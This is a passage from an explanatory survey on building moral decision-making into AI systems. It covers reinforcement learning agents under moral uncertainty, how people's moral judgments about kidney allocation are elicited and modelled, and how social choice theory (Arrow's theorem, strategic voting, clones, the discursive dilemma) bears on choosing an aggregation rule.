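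### Agents that learn under moral uncertainty

Philosophers usually discuss single choices, but a machine makes many small ones, each leading to the next. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tested two voting methods on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids containing trolley problems. A utilitarian theory counted all harms, and a duty-based theory counted only harms that the agent caused.

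In *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. When there was only one dilemma to vote on, each learner used its whole budget, so the more credible theory won no matter how many lives were at stake. Nash voting also failed to find compromises, for example in a grid where the agent could push a large man in front of a trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group.

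| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Let it hit *X* people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, even though diverting it is a natural compromise when the credences are similar. Training the learners against unpredictable opponents produced some compromises, and requiring them to spread one budget over two dilemmas made the agent somewhat more sensitive to the stakes.

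Variance voting did better on both counts. Ecoffet and Lehman rescaled each theory by its average variance over all the situations the agent might encounter, so a theory still had more influence when more than usual was at stake. But when they added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent often stopped diverting the trolley in the classic dilemma. This happened even though neither theory would choose doomsday. Split D causes the same problem in the supplies example. Adding the doomsday action did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that the best method may depend on the setting, and called for tests in more realistic environments.

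Later researchers have questioned whether credences should stay fixed. Szabo and Modgil adjust them separately for each action. Their firefighting robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger. The robot's prediction about the insulin is unreliable, so they multiply the utilitarian credence for that action by 0.1 and rescale the two credences to sum to one, which gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the duty to rescue. The credences for saving the patient do not change.

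Strangely, this can lead the robot to choose an option that every one of its theories ranks lower, and Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. In a variant with two utilitarian theories, both give a higher score to saving the insulin, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. After the adjustment, the expected scores are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it is necessarily a flaw.

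However, the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change which option it ranks higher or by how much, but the expected scores become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. Adjusting credences for each action therefore requires the theories' scores to share a zero point as well as a unit.

*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning differently, to train language models to apply a particular framework, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to unfamiliar situations. The training data build on 680 morally ambiguous scenarios, and the reward depends on both the model's decision and its reasoning. Such a model might supply each theory's verdict, but a designer would still need a way to combine the verdicts.

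Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses no credences and returns to an approach closer to Ross's. In this design, a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge can learn that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, and which reason has priority if it cannot act on both. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects the robot after particular cases, and the robot adds a reason or a priority in response. Separate components then make it act on the resulting obligations.

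In early experiments in small simulated worlds, the robot learned its obligations from this feedback and acted on them, although a rule-based program was used as the judge. Because the reasons are explicit, the robot can justify its actions without placing different theories on a common scale. But a priority between two reasons is cruder than a weight. If the judge has put rescue first, the robot may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. With only those two reasons and that priority, it would also push five people off to rescue one.

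## Collecting people's moral judgments

Dargasz's robot learns from a judge who corrects it one case at a time. A designer who wants the judgments of hundreds of people needs a faster method, usually an online survey, and must then turn the answers into numbers that a program can apply to cases the survey didn't include. Researchers call this process elicitation. Several of the most detailed studies of it concern kidney transplants, where patients outnumber organs and someone has to decide who gets one first.

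### Whom to ask, and how

Besides deciding who has standing, a designer has to choose whether to collect judgments from experts or the public. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different policies for allocating organs. The kidney studies described below all recruited members of the public online, most of whom had no immediate stake in the answers.

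The most common method is to present two cases and ask the person to choose one. This is easy to do, but it does not reveal how strongly the person prefers that case. Ranking five cases gives the person's preference in all ten pairs at once, though it takes more effort. Ratings do capture strength. In an example from Conitzer, people rate how wrong it is to throw a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during your talk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). However, one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 3.

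A survey can also ask for exchange rates, such as how many gallons of gasoline are as bad to use as one bag of trash is to produce. Conitzer shows that combining such answers can produce inconsistent rates even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three people think a bag of trash is as bad as 1, 2 and 3 gallons of gasoline respectively, and that a gallon is as bad as clearing 300, 100 and 200 square metres of forest. Their answers imply that a bag is as bad as clearing 300, 200 and 600 square metres. The median rates are then 2 gallons per bag, 200 square metres per gallon and 300 square metres per bag, but the first two imply 400 square metres per bag. The designer therefore has to fit one consistent set of rates to all the answers instead of taking each median separately.

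Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans and showed them descriptions of five ways to decide. Many said they gave each feature of a patient a weight and added up the weights. When the interviewers asked for the weights, these participants could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Most researchers therefore infer the weights from people's choices instead of asking for them directly.

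### Choosing the features

Respondents see each case as a short list of features. They may use any feature on the list, and the fitted model cannot give weight to anything left off it. For example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the possible victims of a self-driving car by features that include gender, age and health. A model fitted to such data can learn to favour one sex. The kidney surveys do not mention sex, so their models cannot learn this directly, whatever the respondents think.

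In the interviews, before showing any cases, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which features should count. Without prompting, almost everyone named race, gender, religion and sexual orientation as features that should not count. Almost everyone thought age was relevant, although some worried about discrimination against older patients. Participants disagreed about dependants, drinking and criminal records. Most rejected the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, but a few wanted a patient's job or contribution to society to count. If researchers leave occupation out of a survey, they rule out the view of those few before anyone has answered a question.

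Leaving out information can also cause problems, because people fill the gaps with assumptions. Some participants said they would need to know more about the patients and might then change their decision. If someone makes different assumptions on different days, their answers may change even though their values have not.

### From choices to weights

The usual way to infer weights is a random-utility model. It assumes that a person gives each option *x* a score,

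*U*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + ε,

and chooses the option with the higher score. Here *x*ⱼ is the value of feature *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and ε is random noise, which differs each time. If the noise follows a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed noise gives the similar Thurstone–Mosteller model. For either model, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising the sum of ln *P* over those choices.

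In the supplies example, suppose people judge each split by two features: the total gain in hundreds of units, which is 4.6 for A, 3.4 for B and 3.0 for C, and the lowest individual gain, which is 1, 2 and 3. Of 100 people who compare A with B, 60 choose B. Of 100 who compare B with C, 70 choose C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(60/40) = 0.41 for B over A and ln(70/30) = 0.85 for C over B. The weights must therefore satisfy

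−1.2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0.41
−0.4*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0.85,

so *w*₁ is 0.55 and *w*₂ is 1.07. These weights reproduce both percentages exactly, which makes them the most likely ones. With more comparisons than weights, the computer has to find the best compromise.

The ratio of the weights implies that people would give up about 190 units of total gain to raise the lowest gain by one unit. The model also predicts choices that nobody has made. It predicts that 78% of people would prefer C to A. The moral parliament's delegates might propose a mixture of A and C, and the model predicts that 54% of people would prefer that mixture to B.

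The size of the weights is harder to interpret. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that choosing a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9 does not mean that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. The model measures weights relative to the noise in people's answers. If people answered more carefully and the noise halved, every weight would double, even if nobody's values had changed.

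### Do people give the same answer twice?

Surveys usually ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study, which described patients by four features, and 52 in a second, which used five.

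On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The second study also included three pairs that divided people. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. On these three pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who departs from it 14% of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers about 24% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

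On the pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others, so haste does not seem to explain the departures. Their answers varied most when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A random-utility model predicts this pattern, since noise can only reverse a choice when the scores are close.

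The weights may also change, which the model does not account for. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and counted how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same with imaginary respondents who always followed one rule.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
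| Same person, two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the fixed rule produced 11% to 12% disagreement, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions may therefore come from the fitting rather than the person. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise.

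Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight features and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to between 6% and 20% of the repeated questions, and more often on the harder ones. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart in time.

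The researchers then compared the 147 people whose answers and weights were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom neither was. The unstable group considered more features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on each person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group and usually got worse in later sessions. The two kidney studies share five authors, so a replication by other researchers would be useful.

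People also differ from one another, which a single model fitted to everyone's answers hides. A person's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with one dimension for each feature. If the cases vary equally in every direction, two people whose arrows are θ degrees apart disagree on θ/180 of the pairs, from none when the arrows point the same way to all when they point in opposite directions. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, report an average angle of 57 degrees among the 404 participants, which implies disagreement on about 32% of pairs. The largest angle was 147 degrees, which implies 82%.

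### How people actually decide

In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a feature counts the same, whatever the other features are. But half of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or departed from this in other ways. One participant cared whether a patient had dependants, but not whether there were one or two. Others counted dependants only if they were young. In difficult cases, some people let a single feature decide, while others gave each patient points.

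Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model to capture such habits. It first learns how a person edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some". It then adds up the edited values for each patient and compares the totals. The model correctly predicted 90% of the choices kept out of its training data in each of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, while logistic regression, which uses a plain weighted sum, got 90% and 89%.

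A weighted sum can therefore predict choices well while misdescribing how people make them. For one participant, the two-stage model showed that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants, which logistic regression could not show. Such errors are likely to matter most in unusual cases. A weighted sum gives a patient with six dependants three times as much credit for them as a patient with two, but someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants would treat both alike. Tests on ordinary pairs of patients will seldom reveal this difference.

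### Letting the program pick the questions

Answering dozens of questions is tedious, so some researchers use active learning, in which a program picks each new question based on the earlier answers. In one version, the program picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions on simulated people who answered up to 50 questions each.

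Both versions learned faster than random questioning as long as people's weights stayed the same. When the weights changed partway through, the better version usually recovered quickly if there were five features. With ten, it often did no better than random questioning, or did worse, because it still relied on outdated answers. Active learning also lost much of its advantage when people's reasoning was very different from a weighted sum. The better version handled noise in the final choice well, but not weights that fluctuated from question to question.

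The most informative questions are close calls, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people answer these least consistently. A designer still has to ask them, because many different sets of weights fit the easy cases.

### Unstable, uninformed and prejudiced answers

Asking the same question several times reduces random error. If someone departs from their settled view 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of three answers will be wrong about 5% of the time and the majority of five about 2%. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are as high as in kidney allocation, but consider a single session adequate if the answers are likely to be clear. Repetition does not help if someone has no settled view. They may be indifferent between two patients even though the choice matters to the patients, so a survey should let people answer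 that they cannot choose.

A change of mind may also be an improvement. In the larger survey, many people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that a designer should prefer these people's earlier answers if they were getting tired, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them. The designer cannot tell which happened from the choices alone.

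**Deliberation** gives people time to work out their views and correct misunderstandings. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the conversation. One had said that work hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. The interviewer can also influence the result. The interviewers mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several participants then counted waiting time only if it fell within that range. This was reasonable, but a different briefing might have led to a different threshold.

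**Filtering** removes answers that the designer considers worthless. Few people would object when Boerstler and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a pair in which one patient would lose a decade of life from the transplant. To remove prejudice, a designer could delete a feature such as sex, set its weight to zero or exclude people whose answers depend on it. But deciding which judgments are prejudiced requires an ethical view. For example, a designer who removes the weight on sex but keeps the weight on criminal records is treating only the first as a prejudice. Designers turned to the public to avoid imposing their own ethical views.

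One response is to filter judgments by consistency instead of content. This would give more influence to people with simpler views, because the least consistent people in the larger survey also considered the most features.

Letting respondents choose the filter is more promising. Designers can ask them which features should count before showing them any cases. If almost everyone rules out race, a designer who removes its influence is enforcing the public's standard. This does not work for criminal records, because people disagree about them, and someone still has to decide how large a majority is enough. The law can settle some of the remaining questions. For the rest, the designer can publish the results with and without the filter so others can see whether the filter changes the decision.

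**Asking for reasons** makes filtering more precise. Someone who gives a heavy drinker lower priority may expect the transplant to fail or think the patient deserves it less. A designer might accept the prediction but not the judgment of blame, yet both lead to the same choice. Listing expected years of life and risk of rejection separately, as the larger survey did, partly solves this problem, because any weight people still give to drinking is then more likely to reflect blame.

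People's accounts of their reasons are not fully reliable either. Some interviewees changed strategies from one pair to the next. When asked how they had decided, many confused their own method with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

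## Choosing the rule that combines judgments

Even if everyone gave perfectly reliable answers, a designer would still have to choose a rule for combining them. In the supplies example, that choice alone can determine who gets what. Suppose all 100 people rank the three splits by their own gain.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (45 people) | A | B | C |
| Site 2 (25 people) | B | C | A |
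| Site 3 (30 people) | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 45 first places, against 30 for C and 25 for B. Under the Borda count, B wins with 125 points, against 90 for A and 85 for C. B is also the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the next option listed on them. It removes B, and because B's 25 supporters all prefer C to A, C then beats A by 55 to 45.

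The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that such disagreements between rules are easy to find. Some of the three results are easier to defend than others. Plurality picks A even though a majority prefers each of the other splits to it. Instant runoff removes B without counting the 75 people who rank it second. B looks like the best choice for these ballots, but a designer has to choose the rule before seeing them.

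### What to ask of a rule

Social choice theorists therefore compare rules by their general properties, or axioms. Six of them matter most here:

- *Unanimity*, or the weak Pareto principle: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- *Anonymity*: if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if two options swap places on every ballot, they swap places in the result.
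- *Monotonicity*: moving the winner up on a ballot, with no other change, never makes it lose.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- *Independence of clones*: adding near-copies of an option does not help or hurt that group of options as a whole.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority voting is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally, and responds positively to votes, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. A rule that requires two-thirds support to depart from a default treats the options unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this may be justified, for example when a jury presumes that a defendant is innocent.

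With three options, the familiar rules start to fail. Instant runoff violates monotonicity, which means an option can lose because more people support it. Suppose 39 people rank the options X, Y, Z, another 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and 26 rank them Z, X, Y. Instant runoff removes Z, which has the fewest first places, and X beats Y by 65 to 35. Now suppose ten of the 35 switch to X, Y, Z. Y then has only 25 first places, so instant runoff removes Y instead of Z, and Z beats X by 51 to 49.

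The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the supplies example, it ranks A above C by 90 points to 85. If six people at site 1 move B from second place to last, C gains six points and overtakes A, although nobody has changed how they rank A relative to C.

Axioms also help check systems that contain no written voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe axioms as an "audit vocabulary" for rules that a neural network has learned from data. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a whole deployed AI system as a function from people's preferences to outcomes, which can be tested against the same axioms.

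### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked which rules could meet a short list of conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of the list:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- It satisfies unanimity.
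- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever anyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

In the proof, a group is *decisive* for X over Y if the result ranks X above Y whenever every member does and everyone else ranks Y above X. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The rest of the proof narrows that group down to one person.

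A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for X over Y. Let its members rank X above Y and Y above Z, and let everyone else rank Y above both X and Z. The result puts X above Y because the group is decisive, and Y above Z because everyone agrees. Since the result is a ranking, it also puts X above Z. The others may have ranked X and Z either way, and preferences about Y cannot affect that pair, so the group is decisive for X over Z as well. Similar steps show that it is decisive for every other pair.

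Now take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Suppose people vote as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | X, Y, Z |
| The other part | Y, Z, X |
| Everyone else | Z, X, Y |

The whole group ranks Y above Z, so the result does too. If the result also ranks X above Z, then the people who voted X, Y, Z got their way against everyone else, so they are decisive by themselves. If it doesn't, Z ranks at least as high as X, so Y ranks above X. Only the people who voted Y, Z, X wanted that, so they are decisive by themselves. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

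The theorem shows that some ballots will make a rule misbehave, but not how often this will happen. An and Du complain that guarantees of this kind usually concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed. A designer who expects a particular kind of ballot can simulate many such ballots and count the failures. Consulting only a sample of people does not remove the underlying problem, since *Representative Social Choice* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), proves similar theorems for decisions based on a sample of people and issues.

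### The price of dropping a condition

Few designers would accept a dictator, so they have to give up one of the other four conditions.

**The result as a ranking.** A machine that needs only one action may not need a complete ranking. But if the majorities form a cycle, the choice of a machine that compares two options at a time will depend on which two it compares first. A milder change than giving up the ranking is to require consistency only for strict preferences and not for ties. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this change, with the other conditions kept, gives a veto to every member of some fixed group. If every site has a veto, the supplies example ends in a three-way tie, because ranking any split above another draws an objection from at least one site.

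**Unanimity.** Amartya Sen showed that unanimity can conflict with individual rights, though it seems the hardest condition to give up. In his example, Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read a scandalous novel. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. Prude most wants nobody to read it, then himself, then Lewd. If each may decide about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. A system that protects rights with hard constraints will therefore sometimes have to overrule a preference that everyone shares. Szabo and Modgil's credence adjustments can also violate unanimity among moral theories.

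Most familiar voting rules violate **independence of irrelevant alternatives**, and there are good reasons to do so. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example in which four of five kindergarten children prefer X to Y. Under X, each of the four gets 1,001 toys, and the fifth child dies of an illness. Under Y, each of the four gets 1,000 toys, and the fifth child recovers. A rule based only on how the children rank X and Y registers a four-to-one majority for X. A rule that also used their rankings of other conceivable outcomes, such as one of the four dying instead, could take into account how little the extra toy matters to them. The drawback is that the result may then depend on which options are on the list and on how voters choose to rank options that have no chance of winning.

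**Accepting every combination of rankings.** A designer can drop this condition only if people's preferences have a helpful structure, as they do in the supplies example.

### When the options lie on a line

The three splits, from least to most equal, are A, B and C. Each person has a favourite point on that line and likes the other options less the further they are from it, so nobody ranks B last. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are *single-peaked* in this way and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. With 100 voters, two are in the middle, the 50th and 51st along the line, but both favour B, so B is still the Condorcet winner.

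This requires everyone to order the options along the same line. Tax rates or temperatures might allow that, but moral options often differ in several ways at once. If the agency could divide a fixed stock however it liked, and everyone still voted for their own gain, no division would be a Condorcet winner. Any two of the three sites form a majority, and some pair could always gain by taking supplies from the third.

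Discussion before the vote may help people see a question in the same terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this, but more evidence is needed. A designer can also check whether the options can be arranged along a line that fits all the collected ballots, but needs another rule in case they can't.

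### Strategic voting

People who know the rule may submit false rankings to get a better result. Under plurality, A wins the supplies vote, which is the worst outcome for site 3. If 21 of the 30 people there vote for B instead of C, B beats A by 46 to 45. Under instant runoff, C wins, which is the worst outcome for site 1. If six people there falsely rank B first, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and B then beats A by 61 to 39.

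Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule entirely prevents strategic voting. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings and always pick exactly one winner. If at least three options can win and no single voter always determines the winner, then for some set of ballots, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

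The Borda count is a well-known example of a rule that voters can manipulate by misreporting their preferences. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Suppose one voter ranks four options W, X, Y, Z, and two others rank them X, W, Y, Z. X wins by 8 points to W's 7. If the first voter moves X to the bottom, X drops to 6 points and W wins. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was only for honest people.

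Strategic voting can also backfire. If 21 people at site 1 put B last to help A, the Borda scores become 90 for A, 104 for B and 106 for C, so C wins, which is site 1's worst outcome. Voting strategically with success requires good information about how others will vote. For some rules, finding a successful strategy is also NP-hard in the worst case, but this gives only limited protection against manipulation.

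Some strategic voting is also harmless. The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish supporting a real compromise, as site 3 does when it votes for B, from lying about an option to damage its chances. Under plurality, site 3's strategy elects the Condorcet winner. Strategic voting is more worrying when only some voters know how to do it, because they gain influence at the expense of the rest.

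Relaxing the theorem's conditions can prevent manipulation. With two options, nobody gains by voting against their preference in a majority vote. With single-peaked preferences, nobody gains by misreporting their preference if the rule chooses the middle voter's favourite. For example, someone who favours the most equal split cannot move the result further towards equality by exaggerating.

### Near-copies of an option

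Software often generates its own list of options. The traffic planner, for instance, produces many candidate paths, and some may differ by only a few centimetres. Under some rules, these near-duplicates can change which option wins.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) defines a set of clones as two or more options such that no voter ranks any other option between them or level with one of them. Suppose the agency adds two near-copies of C to the supplies example, differing only in the packaging, and everyone ranks them just below C. The first three options now have these Borda scores:

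| Option | Original list | With two near-copies of C |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 180 |
| B | **125** | 265 |
| C | 85 | **285** |

C wins, although no one prefers either of the added copies to C. Everyone who ranks C above B now also ranks both copies above B, so each of these ballots puts C three points ahead of B instead of one. Ballots that rank B above C still put B only one point ahead, because the copies rank below both. Anyone who controls the list can therefore help an option by adding slightly worse versions of it.

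Under plurality, copies have the opposite effect. If A comes in two versions and site 1 splits its votes between them 23 to 22, C wins with 30. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) argues that neither effect seems right, because if an option deserves to win without its near-copies, either it or one of them should win when they all compete.

Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the axiom in the 1980s, tested several well-known rules and found that only single transferable vote (equivalent to instant runoff when there is one winner) satisfied it. But *Cloning in Elections* (2014) points out that this rule violates monotonicity and may reject a Condorcet winner, as it does in the supplies example.

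Tideman and Thomas Zavist devised *ranked pairs*, which avoids both problems. The rule lists the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the supplies example, B beats A by 55 to 45 and beats C and both copies by 70 to 30, so B wins with or without the copies. However, ranked pairs doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and like most rules it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

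Independence of clones also leaves open which clone should win. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) examines a stricter condition, which requires a rule to choose the best options from the best sets of clones. For example, a planner with 50 versions of a safe path should apply the same rule again to choose among them. Similar concerns have led to research on clone-robust training for language models.

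### Majorities that contradict themselves

A designer could ask people a series of moral questions, rather than asking them to rank whole options, and write the majority's answers into the program as rules. These answers can contradict each other even if each person's own answers are consistent.

Suppose the agency once promised equal shares, and three judges have to decide whether it must keep the promise. They all agree that it must if and only if both conditions hold: site 3 obtained the promise fairly, and a fairly obtained promise still binds in an emergency.

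| | Was the promise fairly obtained? | Does such a promise bind in an emergency? | Must the agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars described for courts in the 1980s. It has the same structure as Condorcet's cycle, where majorities accept "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than Z" but reject "X is better than Z".

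Majority voting on separate questions can fail like this exactly when some set of three or more possible answers is contradictory, but removing any one answer makes it consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that if the questions include two independent claims and the claim that both are true, no rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of individual judgments, always give complete and consistent answers, treat the judges equally, and settle each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question.

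A designer has several ways out, and they lead to different decisions:

- A *premise-based* rule takes votes on the first two questions and works out the third. The agency must keep its promise, although two of the three judges think otherwise.
- A *conclusion-based* rule takes a vote only on the third question. The agency is free to break the promise, but it has no agreed reason to give.
- A *supermajority* rule accepts an answer only if more than two-thirds of the judges support it. This guarantees consistency here, but every question gets a vote of exactly two to one, so the rule settles nothing.
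- A *distance-based* rule picks the consistent set of answers that differs least from the judges' answers in total. Here each judge's own set differs from the others by four answers in total, so the rule produces a three-way tie.

The premise-based rule suits explicit encoding best, because the program can justify its decision with reasons that a majority accepts, but it is open to manipulation. If Judge 2 cares mainly about the conclusion, he can pretend to believe that such promises do not bind in an emergency. The majority then rejects that premise, and the agency is free to break its promise. The designer also has to decide which questions count as premises.

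### Using more than rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters provide only rankings. A rule could also count how strongly people feel, and Baum quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might counter a "minor, muddled preference" of 60%. In a vote between A and B, for example, B wins by 55 to 45. But the 45 who chose A would each lose five units if B wins, while the 55 who chose B would each lose three units or one if A wins. If votes are weighted by these stakes, A wins by 225 to 105. Weighting votes by stakes always picks the option with the higher total welfare, provided the stakes are accurate.

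Sen showed that measuring strength of preference is not enough to escape Arrow's result unless the rule can also compare people. Maximin requires comparing how well off people are, to identify the worst-off person. Total welfare requires comparing their gains and losses, but not who is better off to begin with. When both kinds of comparison are possible, a theorem from 1978 shows that a few further conditions, including anonymity and a minimal concern for equality, leave only two kinds of rule. One maximises total welfare, and the other is a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. A designer who collects scores from the public therefore faces the same choice as one who encodes a theory.

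Another approach rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, as Lockhart did with moral theories, and adds them up. Peitler and Schlag derive it by relaxing Arrow's conditions slightly. They point out that Arrow also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that removing options never changes how the rule ranks the others. If a designer relaxes that assumption, each person's scale runs from the worst to the best option on the list, whereas relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives instead gives a scale that covers every option that could arise.

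If people's gains measure how much they value each split, the rescaled totals for A, B and C are 45, 47.5 and 46.7, so B wins. As with moral theories, adding split D, which gives everyone one unit, makes C win. C then totals 57.9 and B 56.9. Fixing a longer list of possible options in advance would prevent such reversals, but someone would have to decide which options count as possible.

Voters can also give grades, such as "good" or "poor". Taking each option's median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Suppose everyone calls nine units excellent, four good, three fair, two poor and one bad. The median grades are bad for A, good for B and fair for C, so B wins. Now suppose the people at site 1, who were hoping for nine units, call four units poor and three units bad. Everyone still ranks the options in the same order, but B's median falls to poor while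 C's stays at fair, so C wins. Grades therefore work only if people mean roughly the same thing by them. Voters who want a particular option to win may also exaggerate their grades, though those who want an option's median to be close to their own grade have no reason to lie.

### Which rule for which decision

None of these rules reliably protects minorities. If the same 55 people outvote the same 45 on a hundred similar decisions, the 45 lose every time. When decisions repeat, a *proportional* rule can give each group influence in line with its size, and Baharav and colleagues show that suitably averaging people's weights can achieve this. Bachmann and colleagues also point to existing methods for choosing several winners or dividing a fixed total, which can leave room for minority views within a single decision. When a decision must have one winner and could do serious harm, a hard constraint,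 such as the floor of two units, is safer than any voting rule.

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Majority vote | Ignores how much each person has at stake |
| One-off choice among a few distinct options, with little risk of manipulation | Borda count or ranked pairs | The Borda count may reject a Condorcet winner, while ranked pairs ignores the size of differences in rank |
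| Many options, some nearly identical | Ranked pairs | Ignores strength of preference |
| High risk of manipulation | The middle voter's favourite, or a majority vote between two options | Needs single-peaked preferences, or someone to choose the two options |
| Reliable measurements of gains and losses | Total welfare or maximin | Needs comparisons between people |
| Several connected yes-or-no questions | Premise-based majority vote | May contradict the majority's view of the conclusion |
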